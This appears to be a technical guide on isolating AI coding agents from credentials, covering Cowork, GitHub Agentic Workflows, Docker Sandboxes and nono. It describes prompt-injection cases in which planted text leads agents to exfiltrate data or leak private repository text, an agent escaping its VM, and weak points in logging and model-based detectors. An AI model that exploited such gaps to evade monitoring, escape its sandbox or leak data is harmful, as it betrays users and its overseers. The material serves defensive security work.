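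Cloud sessions use a safer arrangement, in which all traffic leaving the sandbox passes through an outside proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass. For a developer building a supervisor on a laptop, the host is also a better place for this kind of check than the sandbox.

### Allowed domains as grants of capability

After the incident, Anthropic suggested treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function that the agent can reach at that domain. It had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. By allowing its own API so that Claude could respond, Anthropic had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

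The same is true of other common entries. Developers allow package registries so an agent can install software, but people can also publish to a registry. Anthropic's documentation warns that when many organisations share a host, such as the npm registry, a command in the sandbox can send data to an account outside the company. The session-token check doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to Anthropic's API.

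An operator can narrow the agent's access by asking what a stranger with an account at each permitted domain could receive there. If the agent only needs to download packages, a private mirror that accepts no uploads is safer than the public registry. If it only needs to read one GitHub repository, a proxy can allow only that repository's address. The proxy should also check the credential, because a rule based on the address alone would miss a case like Cowork's, where the function was permitted but the account was wrong.

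Even a check of destination and credential covers only the first connection. Smalley (2026) reported in October that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data leave despite its network allowlist (*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). According to Smalley, Vercel told the researchers it needed time to find a patch.

### Custom proxies and mature isolation software

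Anthropic also found that the hypervisors, the gVisor sandbox and Linux's system-call filter had held up across its products, while the allowlist proxy its own engineers wrote had failed. Anthropic says this is because attackers and researchers have tested the standard tools for years. It therefore focused most of its review on the newer pieces around gVisor before launching code execution in its chat product.

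This advice is hard to follow completely. A hypervisor can't determine which API key belongs to a session, so somebody has to write a component that can, and the fix for the Cowork incident was one more custom proxy. A developer can keep such a component small and review it carefully. For the laptop, that means reviewing the launcher and any credential proxy more closely than the container software.

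Mature software only makes an escape less likely, and Anthropic published its assessment in May 2026. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that an agent in a local Cowork session had left its VM and reached files across the host Mac. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the findings but issued no direct fix, though a later version runs in the cloud by default.

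Anthropic has given other reasons for the move to the cloud. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), an Anthropic employee says that users disliked the local VM's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and that work stopped when they closed the laptop. The move also separates the credentials better. The cloud sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours, and it can't reach a company's private network or a cloud metadata address.

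A cloud session still needs the desktop application to reach local files. The application accepts requests only for folders that the user has connected, and it checks each call against the user's permissions. Because the application is acting for an agent on another machine, the safety of the user's other files depends on those checks. The user also gives up some privacy, because any local file that the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing.

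### What endpoint security tools can't see

Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and file access. Cowork's VM appears to this software as a single hypervisor process on the host, and the software can't inspect what happens inside it. The isolation that keeps the agent away from the host's credentials therefore also prevents the company's security team from seeing what the agent does.

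Moving local MCP servers to the host should have restored some visibility, since they run there as ordinary programs. Cloud sessions remove that visibility again because they don't run on the company's computers.

Administrators can export event records through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. Anthropic concedes that reading these records afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. In June, Cowork activity didn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs or in its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records. By October, the Compliance API included Cowork activity.

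Better records might not have exposed the January attack. Anthropic notes that once planted instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. A record of the destination would have listed Anthropic's API, which every normal session also contacts. To help expose such an attack, the record would need to identify the account behind each request, without storing the key itself.

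The desktop edition for companies with their own model provider also logs the full text of prompts, responses and tool results on the user's computer. The log isn't encrypted, so a secret that a tool prints stays readable there until the session is deleted. The application can sign the entries so that an investigator can detect changes, but the investigator can't tell from the signatures whether someone has removed entries from the end.

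## GitHub Agentic Workflows: an agent without secrets and a separate writer

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as a push or a new issue. GitHub Agentic Workflows, in public preview since June 2026, runs a coding agent inside such a job. The user describes the task in a Markdown file, which a compiler turns into an ordinary Actions workflow (GitHub, 2026). The developer with the laptop could use this service in place of the poller and the launcher, because GitHub starts the job when the event occurs. The credentials then have to be kept from an agent on a *runner*, the machine that executes the job.

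### One trust domain by default

Everything in an Actions job normally shares one trust domain. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the design as of March 2026, model tokens and the keys for tool servers would be in environment variables and configuration files visible to every process on the runner. Sharing one domain suits ordinary automation, where a later step often needs what an earlier step set up. An agent in the same job could read those files, along with SSH keys, /proc and the workflow's logs. It could then leak what it read without an outside server, by writing it into a public issue or comment.

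GitHub's engineers therefore assumed that the agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't and would misuse the channels it is allowed to use. They split the job into containers and moved all writing to a separate job.

### The containers and their credentials

| Part | What it does | Credential it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent container | Runs the agent and its commands | No write token |
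| Firewall | Sends web traffic through a proxy with an egress allowlist | None |
| Model API proxy | Forwards requests to the model provider | The model provider's token |
| Tool gateway | Starts MCP servers and filters what they return | The MCP servers' credentials |
| GitHub MCP server | Reads issues, code and commits | A GitHub token for reading |
| Safe outputs server | Records the changes the agent proposes | None, in the main design |
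| Writer job | Checks the proposals and carries them out after the agent exits | A GitHub token with write permission |

The agent container can reach the outside only through the firewall's proxy. Its requests to the tool gateway also go through the proxy, and the gateway forwards them to the GitHub server, which runs in its own container.

The gateway starts those servers through the runner's Docker socket, so it effectively has root on the runner. GitHub's *Security Architecture* therefore lists it among the privileged containers the system has to trust, along with the firewall and the API proxy.

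The March design aimed to give the agent no access to secrets, but the October version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) lets the agent process have a read-only GitHub token, so "without secrets" is slightly too strong. Write credentials must stay in the later job. The specification is inconsistent about the safe outputs server's access to GitHub. In its main diagram, the server has no access to GitHub's API, but in a newer passage on repository checkouts, the server holds the GitHub token. An operator can check which steps of a particular workflow receive a token by reading the compiled file.

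In the earlier version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, the safe outputs server ran in the same context as the agent. It has moved to an isolated container since March.

### A configuration that allows one comment

The settings go at the top of the Markdown file, above the instructions for the agent. This example lets an agent answer a new issue with a single comment:

```yaml
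---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
tools:
  github:
    repos: "example-org/web-app"
    min-integrity: approved
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
    target: "triggering"
    max-links: 2
---
Read the new issue and ask for any missing details.
```

- **on, issues, types:** GitHub starts the workflow when someone opens an issue.
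- **permissions, contents and issues:** The agent's job may read code and issues. In its strict mode, which is the default, the compiler rejects write permissions here.
- **network, allowed, defaults:** The firewall admits only a basic set of infrastructure addresses.
- **tools, github, repos:** The agent's GitHub tools can read only this repository.
- **min-integrity:** The gateway removes content from anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the other levels, which run from merged code down to text by users with no history in the project.
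- **safe-outputs, add-comment:** The agent may propose comments and no other change to the repository.
- **max:** The writer posts at most one comment per run.
- **target:** The comment goes on the issue that started the run, whatever number the agent supplies.
- **max-links:** The comment can contain two web addresses. The default is 50.

The last line is the prompt. Several of these settings repeat defaults, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, but writing them out helps a reviewer. Since 30 April 2026, the compiler has added permission to create one issue when the author configures no output, so an author who wants a read-only workflow has to turn that permission off, not just leave out the safe-outputs block.

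GitHub's documentation of the permission settings lists two exceptions to the read-only rule. One lets the workflow pay for model calls with the job's built-in token. The other, id-token, lets it request a short-lived identity token for a cloud provider. That token can't change the repository, but the cloud provider may exchange it for a role that can change or delete data there. The safe-outputs checks don't cover those actions, so the role itself has to limit them.

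### From the issue to the comment

Suppose a collaborator opens an issue saying that the login page fails.

1. A first job checks that the person has a role that may start the workflow.
2. A second job cleans the issue's text. It disables @mentions, turns HTML tags into plain text and replaces links to unlisted domains with "(redacted)". It also checks the compiled workflow, whose stored hash reveals changes to the settings.
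3. The agent job checks out the repository, starts the containers and runs the agent. The agent can read related issues through the GitHub server.
4. The agent calls a tool named add_comment and supplies the text. The safe outputs server checks the structure and the limits, then appends the proposal to a file as one line of JSON. The agent gets back an identifier, which confirms only that the server recorded the request.
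5. The agent exits. A further step masks any of the workflow's known secrets in the output files and uploads them to GitHub's artifact storage.
6. A detection job downloads the files and asks a second model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This job has no write permission.
7. The writer job downloads the proposal and checks it again, in a fixed order: structure, number of operations, content, links, target repository and references to other items. Only then does it call GitHub's API.
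8. The comment appears on the issue, with a footer that links to the run.

The second round of checks matters because the first takes place on the agent's machine. The proposal file is under /tmp, and GitHub's current file set-up gives the agent write access to the host's /tmp. Unless another mount hides that file, a compromised agent could write to it directly and skip the server's checks, though the writer's checks would still apply.

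The specification requires the writer to reject the whole batch if the agent exceeds a limit, for example by proposing two comments where the author allowed one. If the batch is within the limit, an invalid proposal doesn't stop the others.

### Limits on use as well as possession

The agent can only fill in a form for one of the operations that the workflow's author chose. It can't send API requests through GitHub's writer, as it could through a credential proxy that forwards any request. The writer uses its token only after the agent has stopped. A prompt injection in the example workflow can't delete a branch or close an issue, because a proposal to do either would be rejected.

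The writer's permissions are narrow too. A writer that posts comments on issues needs permission to write issues, but not to push code. In July 2026 GitHub removed read access to the code from writers that only handle items such as issues and comments. A workflow's author can also give one kind of operation its own GitHub App token.

The model token and the read token get weaker protection. GitHub warns that the API proxy doesn't authenticate callers inside the agent container, so any program there can send requests to the model at the owner's expense. The agent can also read anything that the GitHub server's tools, filters and token allow.

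The limit on comments applies to each run, so if 100 issues start 100 runs, the workflow can post 100 comments. When strangers can open issues, the check on who may start a run therefore matters as much as the configured limit.

### Who chooses the target

A writer that checks the type of operation but not the agent's choice of target is a confused deputy. GitHub tightened several of these rules during 2026. Until August, the agent could by default name an existing comment for the writer to update. Now it can do so only if the author lets it choose among items and a trusted step has listed that comment's ID. The August revision also requires the system to remove any field not declared in the operation's definition before the proposal reaches the writer.

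Rules added on 12 September cover labels and edits to issues. The writer uses the agent's choice of issue only if the author has set the target to a wildcard. Otherwise it uses the issue that started the run or an issue number fixed in the configuration.

The problem is harder when pushing code, because the trusted component has to find the right checkout in a workspace where the agent can write. If it relies on the repository address in each folder's Git settings, it can choose a folder the agent prepared. GitHub added this threat to the specification around the end of September. The system now checks the compiler's list of checkouts first, searches only inside the workspace, and reads the address with a Git command that doesn't run programs named in the settings. It also checks the destination against the author's list before pushing. The agent may still have written the pushed files, so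 GitHub relies on branch protection and review to catch harmful code.

### Harmful text in an allowed comment

The writer's fixed checks can count comments and remove links, but they can't verify that a comment is true. A hijacked agent could tell users that a vulnerable version is safe or advise them to turn off a security setting. Such a comment doesn't need a suspicious link, and an attacker who wants one can host a page on GitHub's own domains, which are allowed by default. GitHub acknowledges in the specification that plausible but inappropriate text within the limits remains a risk.

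The detection job might catch it, but the detector is a language model reading text that a hijacked agent wrote, so a planted instruction could target the detector too. By default, the detector uses the same engine as the agent.

Whether a detected threat blocks the write depends on the mode. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a strict mode, in which a detected threat fails the job and the writer never runs. In May 2026 GitHub specified a second, warning mode. Under that specification, outputs that a person can review afterwards go ahead with a visible caution, a direct push to a pull request's branch becomes a new pull request, and operations that suit neither treatment stop.

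Someone with admin or maintain access can also replay the proposals from an earlier run, including one that the detector blocked, which helps after a false alarm. That person should read the proposals first, because the replay applies them as though the original run had succeeded.

### Private data in a public comment

Restricting what an agent can write doesn't restrict what it can read, and a single comment can publish a file's contents. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes a test for Noma Security in which instructions in a public issue led an agent to post text from a private repository as a public comment. The workflow could post comments and read other repositories in the organisation, both public and private, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

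This did not require a credential to leak. Posting the comment was a permitted operation, and its text came from a README file, so a search for the workflow's secrets would find no match. Levi also found that the right wording could bypass GitHub's existing guardrails against this outcome.

The configuration deserves much of the blame, though Noma presents the case as a vulnerability in GitHub's product. The token that Actions supplies to a job covers only the workflow's own repository, so somebody chose to provide a broader credential that could read private repositories elsewhere. With the repos line from the example and a read token for that one repository, the agent would have had no private text to post. The token is the stronger of the two limits because GitHub enforces it even if the gateway's filter fails.

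GitHub said in March that it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private, and the current specification includes them. By default, a workflow that handles private data can't send it to a public destination. Strict mode rejects any attempt to switch this off, but outside strict mode the workflow's author gets only a warning. This rule depends on where the data came from and where it is going, so no model has to recognise that a paragraph is confidential.

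The integrity filter also reduces the risk by removing strangers' text before the model reads it. GitHub automatically applies the "approved" level to public repositories. An operator who wants the agent to answer the general public has to lower that level, which exposes the agent to text an attacker could have written. Such a workflow should not have access to private data.

The agent's saved memory can also carry text from one run to the next. Since 29 March the specification has required a separate cache for each integrity level. A run that reads strangers' comments can't leave data for a run that reads only merged code, although data may pass the other way.

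### Writes without a human reviewer

Software checks the agent's staged writes before they reach GitHub, and the configuration determines whether a person also reviews them. In the example, the writer posts the comment as soon as the checks pass. GitHub says that configured outputs may publish content or merge pull requests automatically.

An experimental output that GitHub added to the specification in April merges a pull request once its tests, reviews, labels and changed files meet set conditions. Another, added in August, approves a workflow run that is waiting for permission. A maintainer would often look at an outside contributor's code during that wait. The specification limits these approvals to eligible runs, normally for the pull request that started the workflow, and requires the author to supply a credential explicitly.

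Outputs that start other workflows need similar care. The agent proposes only a workflow name and inputs, but the second workflow may hold deployment keys and act on those inputs. A hijacked agent can then influence how that workflow uses its permissions.

An operator has several ways to bring a person back in:

- *Staged mode* shows what the writer would do without doing it. It works for the whole workflow or for one type of output.
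- A protected *environment*, a GitHub setting that guards a group of secrets, can make the writer job wait for a named reviewer.
- The agent can open a pull request instead of changing the main branch, with branch protection requiring a person's approval.

The last option needs the branch rule as well as the pull request. GitHub points out that successfully requesting a review doesn't prove that the repository requires one. Approving every comment in the example workflow would probably be more trouble than an occasional bad reply, but having someone review a merge or a deployment is worth the delay.

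### The compromise on host files

Coding agents need compilers, interpreters and package tools, which earlier steps in the job have often installed on the runner. GitHub lets the agent use the runner's copies. Installing them again in the agent's container would duplicate that work and require the firewall to allow more download sites.

In the March design, the agent's container mounted the runner's entire file system read-only under /host. Empty temporary folders hid the contents of selected paths. A *chroot*, which changes the folder a process treats as the top of the file system, made /host look like the whole machine. The agent could run the installed programs but couldn't alter them.

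Secrecy therefore depended on the list of covered paths being complete. If a setup step saved a cloud key to a path that wasn't on the list, the agent could read it. Listing what to share is safer than listing what to hide, because a forgotten entry only breaks a tool.

GitHub's current documentation describes a narrower mount, in which only some of the system directories are visible and they are still read-only. But the host's home directory and /tmp are now mounted with write access. This removes one set of possible leaks, but the agent can still reach any logins saved in the home directory. A runner that has just started may have nothing valuable there, but a step that logs in to a cloud provider or a package registry may leave credentials behind.

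GitHub's tool for attaching files to an issue refuses paths such as .ssh, .aws and .git-credentials in the home directory. This stops the agent from using the trusted server to fetch those files. It doesn't help if the agent can open a file itself and copy the contents into its comment.

Secret masking gives only partial protection. It searches a few types of text file for exact copies of secrets that the workflow file refers to, and masks all but the first three characters. It would miss a secret that the agent had encoded, or a temporary key that a setup step obtained during the run. It is safer to run steps that need credentials in a different job and give the agent's job only their results. An operator who can't do that should delete the saved logins before the agent starts, and test with a dummy value, as with the laptop's supervisor.

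### Logs at each boundary

Because every request from the agent crosses into another container, GitHub can record it there.

| Boundary | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Firewall | Which network destinations the agent contacted |
| Model API proxy | Metadata about model requests and responses |
| Tool gateway and MCP servers | Which tools the agent called |
| Inside the agent container | Sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables |
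| Between the agent and the writer | The prompt, the proposed operations and any code changes |
| The finished comment or issue | A link back to the run |

The firewall's log would not explain a leak like the one Levi reported, because it would show ordinary traffic to the tool gateway. An investigator would have to compare the gateway's log, which should show a read from a private repository, with the proposal file, which would contain the text that the agent wanted to publish. An automatic rule could make the same comparison before the writer runs, which is why GitHub's engineers describe each logging point as a place where they could also block traffic.

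Records from outside the agent's container are better evidence than records from inside it. Code that controls the container may be able to evade monitoring there, but it can't make a network request without going through the firewall unless the isolation fails.

Logs can also expose data, since anyone who can read a public repository can usually read its Actions logs. The specification treats an error message containing private text as a possible leak, so GitHub's automatic failure report links to the failed run instead of including raw engine logs. This keeps a secret in those logs from being copied into an issue, but the operator still has to check who can open the linked run.

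## Docker Sandboxes: a host proxy that inserts keys, and the flaw fixed in November 2026

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine (VM), either on the developer's computer or in Docker's cloud. On the laptop, the launcher could start one VM for each repair. A credential proxy on the host adds API keys to the agent's requests, so the keys can stay out of the VM. Between September and November 2026, a flaw could make the proxy send a developer's key to an attacker's server.

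### One request to GitHub

Suppose the agent has repaired a test and opens a pull request with GitHub's command-line tool. Pieced together from Docker's documentation and the way HTTPS works, the request goes through these steps:

1. The tool finds the text "proxy-managed" where it expects a token. It puts that text in the authentication header of a request to api.github.com.
2. The tool opens an encrypted connection. The proxy on the host intercepts it and answers in GitHub's place, so the sandbox's encryption ends at the proxy.
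3. The proxy reads the request and compares its destination with the domains for each service the sandbox may use. The built-in GitHub service has six, including api.github.com and gist.github.com.
4. The proxy looks up the GitHub credential on the host. A secret stored for this particular sandbox takes precedence over one stored for all sandboxes.
5. The proxy overwrites the authentication header with the real token.
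6. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, this time to GitHub, and forwards the request. The reply returns the same way.

A *kit*, a packaged configuration for an agent, supplies the list of domains and the header format, and the developer supplies only the secret.

For built-in services, the proxy writes the real token into the header, overwriting anything the agent put there. This also helps against the trick in the Cowork incident if the attacker's key is in that header.

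Docker's experimental *custom secrets* are for services that don't fit this model. Docker generates a random placeholder and puts it in an environment variable. The proxy substitutes the real value only if the placeholder appears in a chosen header of an HTTPS request to a chosen host. Unlike overwriting, this substitution doesn't stop a request that carries an attacker's own key.

An earlier version of the proxy replaced a custom placeholder wherever it appeared in a request, according to Docker's previous documentation. That carried the same risk of leaks as body substitution in Anthropic's vault.

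The proxy now also searches replies for any custom secret it has just inserted, and masks it. This masking doesn't cover the ordinary service keys most developers will use. The proxy recognises the plain value of a secret and three common encodings, but not a secret the service has split across several fields. If a reply is partial or uses an encoding the proxy can't read, the sandbox gets an error instead. The proxy doesn't inspect messages on a WebSocket, a long-lived two-way connection.

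### Why the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate

A program that connects over HTTPS checks that the server has a certificate for the right name, signed by an authority the program trusts. The proxy doesn't have GitHub's private key, so it can't use GitHub's certificate and has to create its own for api.github.com. Programs in the sandbox will reject that certificate unless they trust the authority that signed it.

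The agent-hosting service 21st.dev adds its authority to that list when it builds the sandbox's template, according to its *Security & limits*. The sandbox then never handles the real server's certificate, and the placeholder never reaches the real server. The proxy drops any request that still contains a recognisable placeholder after rewriting.

Programs in such a sandbox can't verify for themselves that they have reached GitHub, so the proxy has to do it on the second connection. Anyone who holds the authority's private key and can intercept the traffic could also impersonate any website to the sandbox. To limit this risk, Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes giving each sandbox its own authority, whose details stay in memory and disappear when the sandbox exits. The sandbox needs only the public certificate. A developer shouldn't have to add the authority to the laptop's own trust list,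 where it would affect the browser and everything else.

The proxy can read whatever passes through it, including prompts and source code. The open-source sandbox nono reduces this exposure by decrypting only connections to hosts where it has to insert a credential or check the request. According to nono's source notes, everything else stays in a tunnel that its proxy can't read.

### Traffic that doesn't fit

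Header insertion works for ordinary HTTPS requests, but several kinds of traffic need something else:

- **Unencrypted HTTP.** Docker's proxy forwards these requests without adding a credential, which keeps the key from crossing the network in readable form. It doesn't remove credentials that the client has supplied, so an attacker's key could still pass if the network policy allows the destination.
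- **Pinned certificates.** Some programs accept only a particular certificate for their service and reject the proxy's substitute. nono's developers chose to let such a connection fail.
- **Other protocols.** A database connection usually has no HTTP header in which to put a key. By default, a proxy that NVIDIA documents for its agent sandboxes relays non-HTTP traffic without inspecting it.
- **Signed requests.** A signature that an AWS tool computes from a placeholder is invalid here too, as with Anthropic's vault.
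- **Sign-in flows.** An OAuth login returns a new token, which the proxy has to catch before it reaches the sandbox. Docker's proxy does this for supported agents and refuses unencrypted token exchanges. A kit can turn the protection off, however, and the sandbox then receives the real token.

### Keychain, file and cache

By default, Docker's sbx tool stores secrets in the operating system's credential store: Keychain on a Mac, Credential Manager on Windows, or a desktop keyring on Linux. Linux servers often have no desktop keyring. In that case, sbx stores secrets in a file in a directory that only its owner can open, and prints a notice that the secret is "protected by file permissions rather than a password".

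Docker's release notes for an early version describe this fallback as encrypted. Docker now warns that any user or process able to read the file can retrieve the credentials, so the encryption evidently adds little protection against a local attacker. A supervisor on a server will probably use this weaker storage, which makes the separate user accounts recommended for the laptop even more important there. An agent inside the VM can't reach the file unless someone mounts the directory that contains it.

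sbx can also store a reference to a secret instead of its value. The reference may point to the password manager 1Password or to AWS Secrets Manager, or it may be a command that prints the secret. The proxy fetches the value when it needs it and keeps it for 55 minutes by default.

If the developer replaces a token in 1Password, the proxy may keep using the old one until the cache expires. Revoking the token at GitHub works immediately, even if the proxy still has it cached. Removing the secret through sbx also takes effect without a restart.

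The cache can cause failures with short-lived tokens. Suppose a command returns a one-hour GitHub token that is already 30 minutes old. The proxy could keep it for another 55 minutes, and GitHub would reject it for the last 25. A developer can shorten the cache duration or have sbx fetch the token for every use.

These commands run on the host with the developer's access. If a command called a helper script in a project folder that the agent could write to, a compromised agent could replace the script and have the host run it. Docker tells developers to keep helpers, and any settings they load, out of writable sandbox mounts. sbx also runs the command from a fresh temporary directory, so a relative path no longer leads into the project.

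### SSH keys that sign but don't leave

For SSH, Docker uses an older technique called *agent forwarding*. An *SSH agent*, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a small program on the host that holds private keys and signs with them on request. A process in the sandbox can send it requests through a socket and get signatures back, but can't read or copy the keys. This lets the process fetch and push code over SSH and sign commits in the developer's name.

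Docker's documentation doesn't mention a limit on these requests like the one in OpenSSH's monitor. A compromised AI agent could request any number of signatures from any key the SSH agent has loaded, and use them to log in to any server that accepts the key and that the sandbox's network policy allows. Stopping the agent or removing the sandbox wouldn't invalidate any commit signatures already made.

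Docker enables SSH agent forwarding by default, except for kits in the newest format, where it must be requested. An operator who doesn't need forwarding should turn it off with the `ssh.agentForwardingEnabled` setting. If the AI agent does need SSH, the operator can run a second SSH agent that holds a single key for one repository and point `sbx` to its socket. The AI agent then can neither read nor use the developer's personal keys.

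### Registry credentials at three levels

A container registry stores the images and kits from which sbx builds sandboxes, and a private one requires a login. Docker lets the developer choose who can cause the use of that login:

| Level | What can use the credential | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|
| Host only | sbx, when it pulls a template or kit to create a sandbox | The agent never publishes images |
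| One sandbox | sbx, and registry requests from the named sandbox through the proxy | One agent builds and publishes an image |
| All sandboxes | sbx, and registry requests from every new sandbox through the proxy | Most agents publish images |

The secret stays on the host at all three levels. A host-only login is fully a supervisor credential, because no request from the agent can make the proxy use it. The other two levels make it an agent credential, which gives the sandbox more authority.

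Registry logins are host-only by default, but an ordinary service secret, such as a GitHub token, is available to every sandbox unless the developer names a specific sandbox. The documentation describes no host-only setting for service secrets. A supervisor's polling token therefore doesn't belong in this store's github entry, even though the agent can't see the token there.

Some private registries direct clients to a different host to exchange a password for a token. Docker's proxy sends the stored registry login to such a host only if the developer has approved its exact address, including the path.

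### The developer's GitHub login

For GitHub access, Docker's documentation suggests this command:

```console
sbx secret set github --command 'gh auth token'
```

The proxy then gets its token from the developer's existing GitHub command-line login. This is quick to set up, and the agent can't read the token. But every request the agent sends to GitHub carries the developer's authority, which in the earlier example covers 30 repositories. The command doesn't specify a sandbox, so the same applies to every other sandbox on the laptop that uses the GitHub service.

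The agent doesn't hold the secret, but it can still use the access the secret grants. If the supervisor also polls GitHub through this login, as Emdash does, GitHub records the actions of both programs as the developer's.

A better arrangement on the laptop is for the launcher to obtain a one-hour token for the repository that needs repair and store it for one sandbox:

```console
sbx secret set github --sandbox repair-142
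```

sbx then asks for the token at a prompt. Since the sandbox's secret takes precedence, the agent now works with the narrow token even if the developer's login is also in the store.

Removing that secret makes the sandbox go back to using the global GitHub secret, if one exists. An operator who deletes the narrow token to cut off a misbehaving agent could therefore give the agent the developer's full access. It is safer to have no global GitHub secret on a machine that runs a supervisor, and to stop the sandbox before removing its token.

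### A recorded approval that the proxy didn't check

Kits that come with sbx can use credentials without separate approval. A third-party kit has to ask, and the developer approves both the service and the domains that may receive the key. sbx saves the answer as a *binding* in a settings file:

```yaml
bindings:
  github:
    apiKey:
      domains: [api.github.com]
```

On 30 November 2026, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs disclosed that the proxy did not enforce the list of domains (Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* is the original account). The proxy checked only that a binding existed for the service's name, then sent the real key to whatever domains the current version of the kit specified.

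A kit's publisher can change those domains after the developer has approved them, because a kit may come from a registry or a Git reference whose contents can change. Kennedy tested this with a dummy key and a server on the same machine, as The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes. The initial approval covered only Anthropic's API. Kennedy replaced the kit with a version that named the test server and created a new sandbox. No prompt appeared, and the proxy delivered the dummy key to the server in readable form. Deleting the first sandbox had not removed the approval.

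The proxy was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. It used its own authority to read the developer's keychain but let the kit choose the destination. Hardy's compiler had no record of what the user was allowed to overwrite, whereas Docker had a comparable record for the key but didn't check it.

The harm is also worse than in most proxy misuse, because a misdirected request gives the wrong server the key itself. The kit's settings alone redirect the key, so the model doesn't have to misbehave.

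Docker's documentation from before the fix was inconsistent on this point. Docker described a binding as "only an approval record" but also said that sbx would ask again if a kit requested domains outside the binding, which didn't happen in Kennedy's test. Docker added that the kit's own insertion rules and network permissions still limited which requests could carry the credential. However, the kit's publisher writes those rules, so they can't restrain a malicious publisher. Kennedy found that a changed kit could add its own server to the sandbox's egress allowlist, again without a prompt.

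### Who was exposed

The flaw affected Docker Sandboxes from version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, until version 0.55.0, released on 30 November, on macOS, Windows and Linux. An attack needed several things to come together:

1. The host had a stored key for one of the affected services.
2. The developer had already approved that service for a third-party kit.
3. The attacker controlled a kit and changed the destination for the key.
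4. The developer launched the changed kit.

The attacker didn't need access to the developer's computer. Two other protections worked in Kennedy's tests. A third-party kit couldn't pass itself off as a built-in agent, and the approval prompt declined by default. Nobody had reported a real attack when the flaw became public.

Thirteen built-in services shared the faulty code. *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists them: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic service. Docker's cloud sandboxes keep their secrets in a separate store, and it isn't known whether they ever had the flaw.

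A developer can't rule out a theft by reading Docker's policy log. The log recorded the connection to the new server as allowed but didn't show that the proxy had added a key to the request. An entry would need to include the name of the service, the destination, the kit's version and the fact that the proxy inserted a credential, but not the credential itself. Without those details, the developer has to look for unfamiliar use in the records of the service that issued the key.

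### Two severity scores

News reports cite a severity of either 8.2 or 5.6 out of 10 for the flaw. The scores differ partly because they use different versions of CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. Kennedy's 8.2 ("high") uses version 3.1, while Docker's 5.6 ("medium") uses version 4.0. Kennedy's own score under version 4.0 is 6.9, also "medium".

Kennedy first published a score of 9.3, then lowered it after reclassifying the attack as local. The attack counts as local because the developer fetches the malicious kit as a file and the attacker doesn't connect to the machine over the network.

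The remaining difference, between 6.9 and 5.6, depends on whether harm to the account behind the stolen key counts. Docker's record, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces, lists a serious loss of confidentiality in Docker Sandboxes itself and no effect on other systems. Kennedy's choice to count this harm is more informative for an operator. A stolen API key harms the account it belongs to rather than the sandbox, through charges from the model provider or unwanted commits on GitHub, and the size of the loss depends on the key's scope. Because service secrets are global by default, the stolen key is often one that every sandbox on the machine uses.

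### What the fix changed

From version 0.55.0, the proxy sends a key only to domains listed in its binding, and it treats a binding with no domains as missing. API keys and OAuth tokens have separate domain lists, so approval for one doesn't cover the other. If a kit requests more domains, sbx prompts the developer to approve them. If the approval rules block a credential on a route the kit declares, the proxy removes the usual authentication headers from the request.

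An unattended supervisor has nobody to answer the prompt. When a binding is missing, the sandbox starts without the credential, and sbx prints a warning if the kit marked the credential as required. The agent then fails at its first call to the service. That is the safe outcome, but the launcher should watch for the warning, or it may keep starting agents that can't work. The operator can write the binding by hand in advance, which also means someone has read the list of domains.

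SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review their earlier approvals, and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. But a theft wouldn't appear in the log, and upgrading doesn't revoke a stolen key, so a developer who ran third-party kits during those eleven weeks has good reason to replace the keys anyway.

Developers must still place some trust in kits. The binding's documented format records a service and its domains but not the kit, so one approval may also cover another kit that asks for the same service and domains. That kit couldn't send the key elsewhere, but it could spend the developer's money at the approved provider. Built-in agents can also change, because their names have pointed to kits labeled "latest" in Docker's registry since version 0.51.0, according to Docker's release notes. For third-party kits,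 an operator can reduce the risk by fetching a fixed commit or content hash and reading the differences before moving to a new one.

### nono's token for one session

nono confines an agent with the operating system's kernel and doesn't use a virtual machine. Its developer is nolabs, a company that Luke Hinds, who built the software-signing project Sigstore, founded with Stephen Parkinson, as Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports. The agent's processes can connect only to a proxy on the same machine, which decides what goes further.

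Without a virtual machine, other programs on the laptop may also be able to reach the proxy's port, so the proxy needs a way to recognise the agent's session. According to nono's documentation, each session has its own random 256-bit token, which the sandboxed program must send with every request. The proxy checks the token, loads the real API key from the system keychain and inserts it in the outgoing request.

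The session token gives more protection than Docker's fixed text "proxy-managed". An attacker who copies the token to another computer gains nothing, because only the local proxy accepts it. Another program on the laptop could use a stolen copy only if it could reach the proxy's port while that session's proxy is running. A compromised agent can still use the token, as can any program in the session that can read it.

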